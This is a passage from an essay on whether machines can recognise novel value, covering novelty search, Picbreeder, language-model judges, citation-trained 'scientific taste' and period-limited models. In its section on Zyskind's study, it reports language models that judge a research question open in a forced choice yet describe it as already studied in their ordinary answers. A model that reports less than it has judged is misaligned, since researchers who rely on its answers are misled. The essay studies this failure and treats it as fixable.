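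The evidence Schmidhuber cites from experiments on people is also about attention. He reports that in 2005 Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi used a related measure, how much an observation changes the observer's expectations, to explain some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches had. But attention does not necessarily indicate value, since people also look at car crashes.

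### Searching for what is different

If the trouble with the publisher's scoring sheet is that it rewards likeness to past successes, one could simply reward difference. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried this with simulated robots. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, measure how novel a behaviour $x$ is by its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours among the current robots and an archive of earlier novel ones:

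$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$th nearest behaviour. If $k$ is 3 and the nearest three are at distances 2, 4 and 6, then $x$ scores 4.

A small neural network steered each robot through a maze. The program copied the networks that scored best, altered the copies slightly at random, and repeated this for up to 250,000 trials. One version scored a robot by how close to the exit it finished. Another, called novelty search, scored it by how far it finished from where other robots had finished. The hard maze had dead ends close to the exit, and a robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with three for the version that scored closeness to the exit and four for a version that chose networks at random.

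This result depended on the outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, a robot could reach a new place just by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search succeeded in only five of 100 runs, compared with two for a search that aimed at the exit. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reported 48 successes for novelty search on the hard maze but no more than 24 on an extremely hard one.

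Remedies other than ignoring the exit may also work. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) splits the score for a maze into many objectives, one for each region, and selects robots that do well on different ones. With 16 or 64 objectives, this did better than MAP-Elites, an established method designed to preserve variety.

If we measured a text's novelty by counting the positions where its characters differ from those of an existing text, random characters would score higher than a new novel. Two English novels of 500,000 characters match at roughly 7% of positions by chance, because spaces and common letters recur, so they differ at about 465,000. A random text of the same length, drawn from an alphabet of 100 symbols, matches either novel at only 1% of positions, so it differs at about 495,000. A better measure would compare plots or themes, but somebody would have to choose which features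 to compare, and that choice might leave out what is new about the next book.

The inventory novel would probably score well on any sensible measure of novelty, since no other book was like it, and so would a lot of bad experimental writing. Lehman and Stanley could tell which novel behaviour was worth having because the program checked whether each robot had reached the exit, but the editor's colleagues had no such check.

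### Breeding pictures

Stanley and his colleagues had also built a website where people did the checking. Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe it in *Picbreeder* as a way to search for designs when it is hard to say formally what makes one good. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each drawn by a small network that computed each point's shade from its position. She chose the ones she liked, and the program showed her altered copies. When she was satisfied, she could publish a picture for other people to continue from. Stanley reports over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 pictures in seven years in *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

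One of the best-known Picbreeder pictures looks like a skull. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose those weren't trying to make a skull. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to reproduce the skull and five other Picbreeder pictures by using each as a target. They kept the same kind of network and the same way of altering it, but replaced the people with a program that favoured whichever pictures looked most like the target. The program made 20 attempts at each picture, with up to 30,000 generations per attempt.

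| Target | Generations when people first made it | Successful attempts out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

On Picbreeder, 74 generations of 15 pictures make 1,110 pictures. Each failed attempt at the skull went through 30,000 generations of 150 pictures, or 4.5 million. Woolley and Stanley conclude that the program failed because it discarded the pictures on the way to a skull for not looking like skulls.

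Woolley and Stanley chose the targets afterwards, though. Picbreeder's users could have arrived at any of countless interesting pictures, while the program had to reach a particular one. They say that a person who set out to breed the skull again from scratch would almost certainly fail. So the experiment shows that people who choose what appeals to them can reach things they wouldn't have reached by aiming, but not that anyone recognised the doughnut as a promising start for a skull. Testing whether a particular user could recognise promising pictures would mean comparing how often other people built on her pictures with how often they built on pictures chosen at random.

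A more recent finding about the networks makes "promise" more concrete. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares the Picbreeder network that draws the skull with a network trained by a standard method to draw the same picture. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single number can open the skull's mouth or make an eye wink. In the trained network, such changes tend to wreck the skull. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains that Picbreeder favoured networks whose altered copies varied in ways people found compelling. Users didn't have to foresee which networks would vary this way, because a picture with dull descendants would have attracted fewer choices.

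Picbreeder handles noise well as long as people find noise boring. It is weaker evidence that people can recognise a new standard. Users welcomed the skull, the butterfly and the car because they already knew what those things looked like, so these pictures are mostly new examples of something people already valued.

### A language model in place of the chooser

Lehman and Stanley later joined the team behind *OMNI* (2023), a method for deciding what a learning program should practise next, which tries to automate the human chooser. The team wanted tasks that are interesting as well as learnable, which suggests they agreed that learnability isn't enough. They thought interestingness was too hard to define, so they left the judgement to a language model, which had learned what people find worth doing from a vast amount of human writing. In the successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model also invents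 the tasks and writes the programs for them. It then compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether the new task is "novel, surprising, diverse, worthwhile".

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, tested this idea directly by rebuilding Picbreeder with users that were models able to interpret both pictures and text. The models chose pictures to breed from and rated one another's work from 1 to 5. When sessions had no fixed length, the models published almost at once, so Earle and colleagues made every session last 20 generations.

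Earle and colleagues judged the human archive more evocative and more diverse. Human users also took bigger leaps. One line of human pictures went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, whereas a model reached its car by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. This judgement was their own instinctive one, and a blind comparison by other people would be better evidence. They also measured how widely the pictures in each archive were spread, by choosing 100 representative pictures and finding how far from them one must go to include all the rest. The human archive scored 0.681. The models scored 0.614 with the standard settings, hardly more than the 0.612 that came from choosing at random. Giving the models 1,000 different personalities raised their score to 0.665. When a model described each picture in words and the spread of the descriptions was measured instead, the models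 with personalities scored 0.734, slightly above the human archive's 0.730.

However, the versions with many personalities also filled their archives with noisy, nondescript pictures. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the project's website, compares these with images that people can't recognise but that an image classifier labels with great confidence. The models thus accepted random-looking textures as interesting, and the measures of variety didn't reveal the problem. In another run, where the models could see ten of their earlier steps, the top-rated pictures were all soda-can lids, each with a perfect score of 5.00.

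The experiment used one family of models, Gemini 2.5, and another might do better. It also gives only indirect evidence about works that break rules, because nobody knows which of the pictures the models passed over would have started something new.

### New ways to win at chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from its network that were new to human players, and found positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and got better at solving them. With only four players, practice alone might account for some of the improvement.

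If the result holds up, AlphaZero had learned something useful that nobody had put into words, and people could learn it from examples. AlphaZero can test a move that breaks the accepted principles of good chess by playing on and seeing whether it wins. Random moves fail this test because they lose.

But the rules of chess define winning, and neither AlphaZero nor the grandmasters changed that definition. (The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly has made a similar point about Go.) The new concepts were better ways to reach the same goal. The inventory novel would be comparable only if readers had already agreed on what a novel should achieve and their only doubt had been whether lists could achieve it.

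### What mathematicians single out

A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but mathematicians ignore most of the theorems it could prove, so they need some other way to judge which ones matter. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a system that writes and gradually improves small programs for measuring how interesting a mathematical idea is. Few of the measures that the language model GPT-4o wrote on its own beat random choice, but the system found some that did much better. It scored measures by how many known concepts they helped to rediscover, such as those of elementary number theory, so a measure would have received no credit for leading to an excellent concept that mathematicians didn't already know.

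Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compares several formal measures with the theorems that mathematicians themselves single out. One test used Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main results of each file. It compared pairs of theorems from the same field, one listed and one unlisted. The ratio of the proof's length to the statement's length ranked the listed theorem higher in 68.5% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The depth of the chain of earlier results beneath a theorem got 72.5%, and a weighted combination of about 15 features got 78.3%, more than any single measure. Counterexamples to the length ratio are easy to find, since a routine calculation can need a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines.

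For theorems, knowing how much other mathematicians later used a result didn't improve the prediction, which is encouraging for recognising good work early. The combination scores theorems higher if they differ from earlier ones, but lower if a general language model rates their statements as improbable. It also has trouble with fine distinctions. Gangloff had a model write dull variants of theorems that people had singled out. Without clues from the surrounding text, the combination picked the original in only 33% of groups, against 21% for guessing, and even that small advantage came from learning how the model wrote its variants.

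New definitions are closer to the inventory novel, because they change what mathematicians can say and which questions they ask. Here, a ranking based on the same kinds of features placed the definitions that contributors had listed above the others in only 60.9% of pairs. A language model did so in 54.9%, and a ranking based on later use in 67.7%. Gangloff found that a definition's form doesn't reveal how useful it will become. He suggests that a program exploring mathematics could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by what people or programs later do with it. A program can easily store thousands of definitions while it waits, but a small publisher can't print thousands of strange novels to find out which ones other writers will use.

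## Machines trained on past human verdicts

A small publisher can't print thousands of strange novels and wait, but it does have records of the books that it and other houses accepted and rejected. It could train a program on these verdicts and ask it about the next manuscript. A simple argument suggests that such a program would never have found the inventory novel:

1. Training fits a learned judge to verdicts that people have already given.
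2. Novel value departs from those verdicts, because the standards behind them leave it out or count it as a fault.
3. So a learned judge will miss novel value.

Leslie (2026), in *Notes on Acquired Taste*, gives a popular version of the argument: AI models what we like, which makes it hard to see how taste might change. He predicts that an AI asked for twenty songs and then for the best of them will choose the one the median listener would call good, and pass over the odd one that is "'wrong' in a suggestive way". He doesn't report trying this.

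### Vallor's mirror

The philosopher Shannon Vallor develops the argument in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024). In her inaugural lecture at the University of Edinburgh, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, she explains each part of the comparison between AI and a mirror. The learning algorithm is the polished glass, the data is the light that falls on it, and the model's answers are the image. She adds that this glass improves as more light hits it. The answers look intelligent because they reflect text that intelligent people wrote, just as the face in a bathroom mirror looks alive although only one person is in the room.

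She told New Humanist (2024) that "all an AI mirror can reflect is the past", because it has no other data. People, she says, can do things they have never done before, such as creating new kinds of stories, new music and better ways of living together. In the lecture, she explains this with Wilfrid Sellars's idea of a *space of reasons*, the shared activity of asking for and giving justifications. She argues that human thought can form new reasons there, while AI mirrors "point backward in time". She worries mainly about what will happen if people let such systems plan their future, because she thinks our present political and environmental course is unsustainable.

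One of her examples shows how a familiar pattern can hide a new case. In a well-known puzzle, someone has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wrong two alone together. When researchers asked the models of the time how to take just a goat across, the answers included several pointless trips back and forth. A program might similarly misread the inventory novel as a conventional novel with the plot missing.

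Vallor also asked language models to describe styles of art that nobody has invented yet. The answers were bio-sculpture, multisensory art and using technology to visualise emotions, all of which artists have already tried. She says she spent ten minutes in an airport hotel bar on a similar question about unwritten stories, and she doesn't compare the answers with what people would say. Most people would presumably do no better, partly because a style that anyone can name in a phrase has probably occurred to somebody already. Inventing a style is also a different task from the editor's, which was only to see that the inventory novel was good once somebody else had written it.

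### People learn from the past too

The editor had also read only earlier work before the manuscript arrived, yet she recognised its value, as others have when they welcomed new kinds of art. Learning from the past is therefore not enough on its own to make a judge miss new value. *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror* (Hudson, 2025) compares a model's ability to generalise with that of a person who learns colour words from a few examples and then applies them to things she has never seen. Leslie concedes that people also model what came before them, "often quite algorithmically".

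The argument therefore needs a difference between how people and machines learn from the past. Vallor thinks that our minds can invent new patterns of thought and that AI mirrors can't. She may be right, but adding this as a premise would assume most of the conclusion. A more promising difference is that the editor could use her own reactions as well as other people's verdicts, since what she read could bore or move her.

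Without such a difference, the conclusion doesn't follow. The first two premises imply that past verdicts don't require a learned judge to accept the inventory novel, but a judge that fits every past verdict may still accept it, as the example of the two learners with their five earlier manuscripts showed.

Past criticism also records changes of standard. "Impressionism" began as a derisive nickname, as Leslie mentions, and the paintings later changed popular taste. A few centuries of criticism would contain many such reversals. A program trained on them might learn which kinds of supposed fault later generations tend to forgive, and use this to predict the next reversal. Astronomers predict eclipses from old observations, so the age of the training data doesn't by itself rule this out. Changes of taste may have too little in common for it to work, but we would have to try it to find out.

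Hudson also points out that developers keep giving models new data. That will eventually help with a new standard, but only after people have judged some inventory novels themselves.

Story (2024) accepts the comparison with mirrors in *Review of The AI Mirror by Shannon Vallor* but draws a more hopeful lesson. Memoirs, rituals and historical fiction also reflect the past, and people use them to understand what has shaped them, which lets them choose more freely. This is a good answer to the worry that such systems will keep us as we are, but it doesn't help the publisher's program, because in Story's examples a person looks at the reflection and decides what to do differently.

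The argument from past data is strongest where a new standard contradicts old verdicts, as with the travel diary, because training on those verdicts teaches the judge to go against the new standard. How much this matters depends on what the training rewards.

### Predicting which paper people will cite

Scientists use the word *taste* for the ability to tell which research is worth doing. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to teach it to language models. They define the potential impact of a paper $p$ as the total number of citations we should expect it to receive, however long that takes:

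$$I(p) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}[c_t(p)],$$

where $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations in year $t$. A good judge, on this definition, can look at two papers from the same field and time and pick the one with the greater impact.

Nobody can observe an infinite sum, so the researchers used the citations each paper had received so far. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they built 720,341 pairs in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. The model read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and picked a paper. It received a reward of 1 if it picked the more cited paper and 0 otherwise, and the training program adjusted the model to increase its reward.

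To test a model, Tong and colleagues showed it each pair twice, in both orders, and counted its answer as correct only if it was right both times. A judge that flipped a coin for every answer would therefore score 25%. These are the results for their main model, which has 30 billion adjustable numbers:

| Test pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs from the same years as the training pairs | 69.7% | 82.7% |
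| 904 pairs of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| 611 pairs ranked by a conference's reviewers | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| 599 pairs ranked by online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the first test it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking's 81.6%. Models trained only on computer science papers also improved in mathematics and physics. The gains on 2025 papers persisted for papers that came out after the untrained model's release, so memory doesn't explain them.

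The 2025 result shows that a machine can learn from past verdicts and apply what it learned to work it has never seen. It doesn't test whether the machine would still succeed if the standards changed, because the researchers who cited papers in 2025 were mostly the same people who had cited papers in 2024, with much the same interests.

Citations also favour topics that a community already cares about. Suppose 5,000 papers on a fashionable topic will be published next year, and each has a 1% chance of citing a particular earlier paper. That paper can expect 50 citations. If a second paper opens up a topic that only 50 people are working on, it can expect ten citations, even if each of them has a 20% chance of citing it. The second paper matters far more to the people who could use it, but the first gets five times as many citations. Tong and colleagues reduce this problem by pairing papers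 from the same subfield, but some topics within a subfield are still busier than others.

Citations also depend on who is already well known. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the *Matthew effect*, the concentration of scientific credit on those who already have status, visibility and citations. Tong and colleagues checked whether their model had merely learned to recognise work by famous people, by testing it on 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same university researcher. Training still helped, but the model could have learned which topics are popular without knowing who wrote anything. In one published example, it picks a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating practice questions, and its stated reasons include the topic's relevance, broader research trends and "citation momentum". These are reasons to expect that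 people will cite the paper, and someone could accept all of them and still think it worthless.

Tong and colleagues warn that some papers get few citations at first and later become highly influential. Their definition counts the later citations in full because it sums citations over an unlimited future, but training can rank such a paper too low because it uses only early citations. Suppose paper A gets ten citations a year for three years and then none, while paper B gets none for ten years and then 20 a year for the next ten. A leads by 30 to 0 after three years, but B leads by 200 to 30 after 20. A model that ranked B higher in year three would have correctly predicted which paper the community would cite more, but its answer would have been scored as wrong in training. The 2025 papers had less than two years to collect citations, so any whose influence came later would have appeared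 unimportant. Tong and colleagues suggest that modelling how citations develop over time could help.

They appeal to Hume's standard of taste, but a year of citations is a much weaker test than the approval of many countries and ages.

The researchers then used a trained judge to reward a second model for proposing research ideas. A panel of three other language models preferred its proposals to those of the untrained version in 81.5% of cases. The second model will presumably learn to stop proposing the kinds of ideas the judge undervalues, and a panel of language models with similar preferences might not detect the loss.

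A machine judge can learn from experimental results instead of human verdicts. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion adjustable numbers on such results. It read descriptions of two methods and predicted which had scored higher on a given benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods. After training, it was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. Such a judge can favour a method that experts dismissed, provided it works. But somebody chose the benchmark and decided what it measures, so this judge, like AlphaZero at chess, learns new ways to succeed by an existing standard.

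### Ninety thousand research proposals

Taste in research also guides what people choose to work on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of language models with those of researchers. They gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 to search, and had them write a total of more than 90,000 proposals for new research. They then compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in the same areas published between January and August 2026.

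They first summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each human paper, a language model checked which headings matched those of similar proposals. Rare matches counted for more. If a fraction $p$ of the human papers match another human paper on some heading, that heading gets a weight of

$$w = -\log_2 p,$$

so a heading on which half the papers match another counts 1, while one on which a sixteenth do counts 4.

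Researchers don't match one another closely either. By this measure, the 2026 papers covered about 12% of one another's ideas on average across the four areas, which Zhong and colleagues call the human level. The models' proposals covered roughly 2% of the ideas, or about 18% of the human level. They did a little better at citing the same literature, reaching about 26% of the human level. They often shared a problem or motivation with a human paper, but hardly ever its approach or plan. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals raised the scores only a little before they levelled off.

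This score is poor evidence of the proposals' quality. A proposal that resembles nothing people did next gets the same low score whether it is bad or an opportunity that everyone overlooked. Among the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings.

Zhong and colleagues therefore asked eleven experienced reviewers to assess 192 documents without knowing where they came from. Half were human papers and half were proposals. Within each half, some documents had a counterpart on the other side and some didn't. Each got two reviews, and these are the average scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

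| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers with a counterpart | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Proposals with a counterpart | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Human papers without a counterpart | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals without a counterpart | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Proposals with and without a counterpart both trailed human papers by about 11 points in overall rating. But reviewers thought the proposals without one were less feasible and less likely to succeed. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these proposals were weak rather than overlooked.

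The reviewers gave human papers without a counterpart slightly higher scores for expected success than those with one, so they weren't marking down every idea that stood apart from the rest. This suggests that, unlike the medical reviewers who gave novel grant proposals lower scores, they didn't simply dislike unfamiliar ideas.

Other features of the comparison favour the human papers. The researchers had carried out and published these ideas, and had presumably dropped many others that failed, while nobody had filtered the AI proposals this way. The blinding was also imperfect. Reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers as the work of AI, and reviewers may expect less of a plan they think a machine wrote.

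Average scores are also a poor guide to rare successes. Reviewers saw only about 48 proposals without a counterpart. If one in 100 such proposals were valuable but overlooked, the chance that the sample contained none would be $0.99^{48}$, or about 62%. The reviewers also had no way to credit a proposal that was good by a standard the field doesn't yet hold. The review supports the narrower conclusion that most of what these models propose outside the human record is worse by present standards.

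### Seeing that a question is open without saying so

A researcher who asks a language model whether an idea is new may get a misleading answer even when the model can tell. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models, all released after the models being tested were trained. The models could search earlier literature but couldn't find the paper that answered each question.

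Zyskind collected two responses to each question. One was an ordinary answer to a researcher who wants to know whether anyone has studied it. The other was a forced choice between yes and no, which the model made in a fresh session with the same papers available. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly chose "no" for 98% of the questions, but plainly stated that the question was open in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Five other leading systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had the same problem, with gaps of 30 percentage points or more between the two rates.

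The ordinary answers were mostly hedged. One question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol answered that researchers had substantially studied this, though the exact setting might still be open. The study it cited covered different privacy settings and used far more of each person's history. When Zyskind had the model check the full text separately, it answered that the study left several key parts unanswered.

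Nearby work seems to cause much of the hedging. Zyskind made a set of questions by altering published ones. When he replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, the share of hedged answers across the six systems fell from 61% to 33%. But when the systems had a paper that answered the question, they said so in 88–100% of cases.

A model that could only match new questions to old ones would probably get the forced choice wrong too. These models mostly got it right, then described the new question in terms of the nearest old study. Among 22 models that read the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgments and their reports. The models were failing to report novelty, and this was fairly easy to fix. When Zyskind built each answer from the model's own forced choice and its separate checks of the cited papers, Astra's rate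 of plain statements rose from 8% to 95%. Vallor's questions about art and stories were ordinary ones, so the answers may also have understated what the models could distinguish.

But a question can be new and worthless, like the page of random letters. Zyskind notes that an open question may make only a small contribution. Reviewers had already accepted the 40 papers, so his main test included no open questions that they had thought worthless, and it can't show whether a model would tell worthless open questions from valuable ones. The editor's colleagues could also see that nobody had published a novel like the one on her desk, but they disagreed with her about whether anybody should.

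### A taste that the models share

Publishing can survive a great deal of bad judgement because editors make different mistakes. Suppose that each of ten editors has a 5% chance of accepting a certain strange book. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

If ten programs replace them and all have the same taste, the chance stays at 5%, however many programs the author tries.

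Alemohammad and colleagues tested how similar models' tastes are by asking them to choose which papers to cite. Each model saw a random 30 of 120 real papers on one machine learning topic and wrote a short review or opinion piece citing no more than ten. It did this 120 times with different random selections. The titles and abstracts were real, but the authors were invented and the dates shuffled, so nothing the model saw revealed which papers were already famous.

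The study tested eleven models from three companies. Each model gave 23–30% of its citations to the twelve papers it cited most, compared with the 15.6% expected from random choice. A single pattern accounted for 68–73% of the variation in the models' preferences, and models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same one. The best mixture of models still kept 55% of the excess concentration of citations.

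Eight human experts made the same kind of choice from 53 of the selections, and their combined choices were no more concentrated than chance would produce. But one of them did 41 of the 53, so this is largely a comparison between eleven models and one person. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open two possibilities, that the models learned a consensus from the citations in their training data or that they converged on a view of how a good paper reads. Either way, if one model doesn't choose an author's paper, the author can't count on another model to choose it.

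Part of the shared taste may come from people. Developers often have raters compare pairs of answers, then train models to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes earlier research that found that raters prefer familiar content and that this preference pushes models towards safe choices. Models' fiction is similarly narrow. Google's Gemma models, for instance, are known for naming characters Elara.

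Training can turn a slight leaning into a rule. Suppose that raters compare pairs of equally good stories and prefer the more familiar one 55% of the time. A judge that earns a reward whenever it agrees with them, as Tong and colleagues' judge did with citations, can earn it 55% of the time by always choosing the familiar story. If it chose the familiar story only as often as the raters do, it would agree with them less:

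$$0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 50.5\%.$$

The reward therefore favours a judge that never picks the stranger story, although the raters picked it in almost half of the pairs.

Raters' preferences are probably only part of the explanation, however. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that the later stages of training, which include learning from such preferences, make a model's writing more predictable but hardly increase its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. It also cites earlier evidence that model judges favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Together, these findings suggest that much of this preference arose earlier, while the model was learning to predict ordinary text.

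A publisher couldn't correct for this by setting the program to prefer improbable text, because readers find a model's more random output only slightly more novel and considerably less coherent.

### A judge that has read nothing later than 1913

All these studies are limited because the people who supplied the right answers held roughly the same standards that the models had learned from. A better test would be to train a model only on text from before a known change in standards, then ask it about the works that caused the change.

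Asking a current model to pretend that it is 1913 is not enough, because such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) also found no evidence that prompting alone produces convincing period writing. Training a current model further on old verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because the model was already trained on later critics' opinions.

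Several groups have trained models only on old text. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 260 billion *tokens*, or pieces of words, of English published before 1930. Its makers converted the scanned pages to text with older software, because modern scan-reading programs can insert present-day facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests whether another model, TypewriterLM, has knowledge from after its cutoff date. It measures the probability the model assigns to each of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, and whether the model can recall them. The model starts to assign lower probabilities to events around its cutoff date, as it should.

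A researcher could give such a model poems published between 1914 and 1925, with the poets' names removed. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* (1922) would be an obvious choice, since it is short and broke many of the rules that readers of 1913 applied to verse. For each poem that later critics admired, the set would need an equally unconventional but forgotten poem from the same magazines. Otherwise a model could succeed just by favouring unconventional poems. The set should also include conventional poems that critics of the time ranked clearly, to check that the model can judge poetry at all. GPT-1914, a small model trained on books published between 1880 and 1914, is less fluent than real writing from the period, and if a model like that failed the test, the reason might be its small size.

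The wording of the question matters because these models learn to continue old text. Given a poem and the first line of a review, the model will predict what a reviewer of 1913 would have written, and may correctly predict contempt. The researcher should ask how readers will regard the poem in 50 years, and record that answer separately. She must also be careful about how the model learned to answer questions, since example conversations written today could teach it present-day taste.

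With 20 pairs of admired and forgotten poems, guessing would pick the admired one about ten times, and 15 or more times in only about 2% of trials. Even a model that scored 15 might be weaker evidence than this suggests, because poets in one movement copy one another, and a model that happened to score one of them highly might score them all highly. Repeating the test with several unrelated changes of standard, such as one in music criticism and one in moral argument, would give better evidence. Comparing the model's choices with those editors made at the time from the same magazines, including their mistakes, would show whether people had done any better.

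It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on judgements of value. *Time Machine Experiments* reports interest in using these models for forecasting and behavioural science, so they do exist, though the larger ones are recent.

A good result would refute the argument from past data for the changes it covered, because a model trained only on the old verdicts would have predicted the new ones. It wouldn't show that the later critics were right to admire those poems. A bad result could reflect events outside the text rather than a merit the model failed to detect. Ezra Pound, for example, promoted *The Waste Land* to editors, which a model given only the text couldn't have predicted.

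## Whether the capacity needs a living, feeling subject

Suppose a model trained only on text from before 1914 picked *The Waste Land* out of a pile of forgotten poems. Some philosophers and biologists would still deny that it had recognised anything, because it isn't alive, feels nothing, or doesn't care whether a poem is good. These are separate objections, though people often treat them as one. A bacterium is alive but probably feels nothing, and someone bored by a poem feels something without caring about the poem.

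### Features that nobody listed

The objection from life starts from a difficulty that programmers met in the 1960s. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969) and called it the *frame problem*. They wanted programs to reason in formal logic about the effects of actions. It isn't enough to tell such a program that moving a box changes where the box is. Logic alone doesn't rule out that moving the box also repaints the walls, so somebody has to add that it doesn't. If there are 20 possible actions and 200 facts to keep track of, and each action changes three of the facts, the programmer needs 60 statements about what changes and

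$$20 \times 200 - 60 = 3{,}940$$

about what stays the same. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

Philosophers took up a broader version of the problem: how to tell which of countless facts bear on what one is doing. In Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), a robot has to fetch its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. The designers then build a robot that works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. Their next robot can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still ruling out thousands of irrelevant ones.

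Chenyu Yang of Southern Methodist University describes taste as the frame problem applied to evaluation, because no fixed set of features can include everything that affects quality. If the inventory novel has 40 lists of 16 objects, its 640 objects make $640 \times 639 / 2 = 204{,}480$ pairs, one of which is the two cradles with different initials. A computer can check all the pairs in a moment, but something has to pick out the cradles rather than the soup spoons. Facts outside the book may matter too. For example, the inventories may move people because many of them have recently lost their homes in a war.

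The philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks that living things can pick out what matters and that programs can't. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a paper whose co-authors include the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, argue roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone can solve a problem, she has to pick out the features of her situation that matter to it.
2. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter, and the ones that matter in different situations have no essential property in common.
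3. If a program picks out the relevant features by searching, it first needs to know where to search. That poses the same problem again, and so on without end.
4. So no program can capture the whole process of picking out what matters.
5. Organisms do pick out what matters.
6. So what organisms do is not, at bottom, computation.

The regress in step 3 resembles the one Dreyfus found in rules for betting on horses. An organism would face it too if it had to search for where to search. Jaeger and colleagues explain that a bacterium avoids this because trial and error over countless generations left it with mechanisms that make it swim towards sugar and away from poisons. A trained network needn't search for what is relevant either, because training leaves it with numbers that make some features count more than others. The regress is therefore a problem for programs that work out relevance by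 explicit search, like Dennett's robots, but not for all programs.

Step 4 is also weaker than it looks, because organisms don't notice everything that matters. The editor's colleagues had both cradles in front of them and missed the connection, and most species that ever lived are extinct. So failing to notice every relevant feature wouldn't set programs apart from organisms.

### Screwdrivers and engine blocks

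Jaeger, the biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue that no list of an object's uses made in advance can be complete. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022), they point out that a screwdriver can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can become the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can deduce one use from another, since a paperweight only has to be heavy, but cracking coconuts takes a hard corner. They call the number of uses *indefinite*, meaning that nobody can know it in advance, whether or not it is infinite.

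*Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) adds that the uses of a screwdriver, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) applies the same idea to the parts of organisms, describing their potential uses as "indefinite and unorderable, hence algorithmically undefinable".

The "hence" is a mistake, because a program can list things that have no natural order. The program that prints every possible text will eventually print every use that someone could describe in English, including "stand for a mobile phone", which nobody in 1900 would have understood. It will also print far more rubbish, and the hard part is telling the real uses from the rubbish. This is much like the editor's problem, though one can at least test a use for a coconut by trying it.

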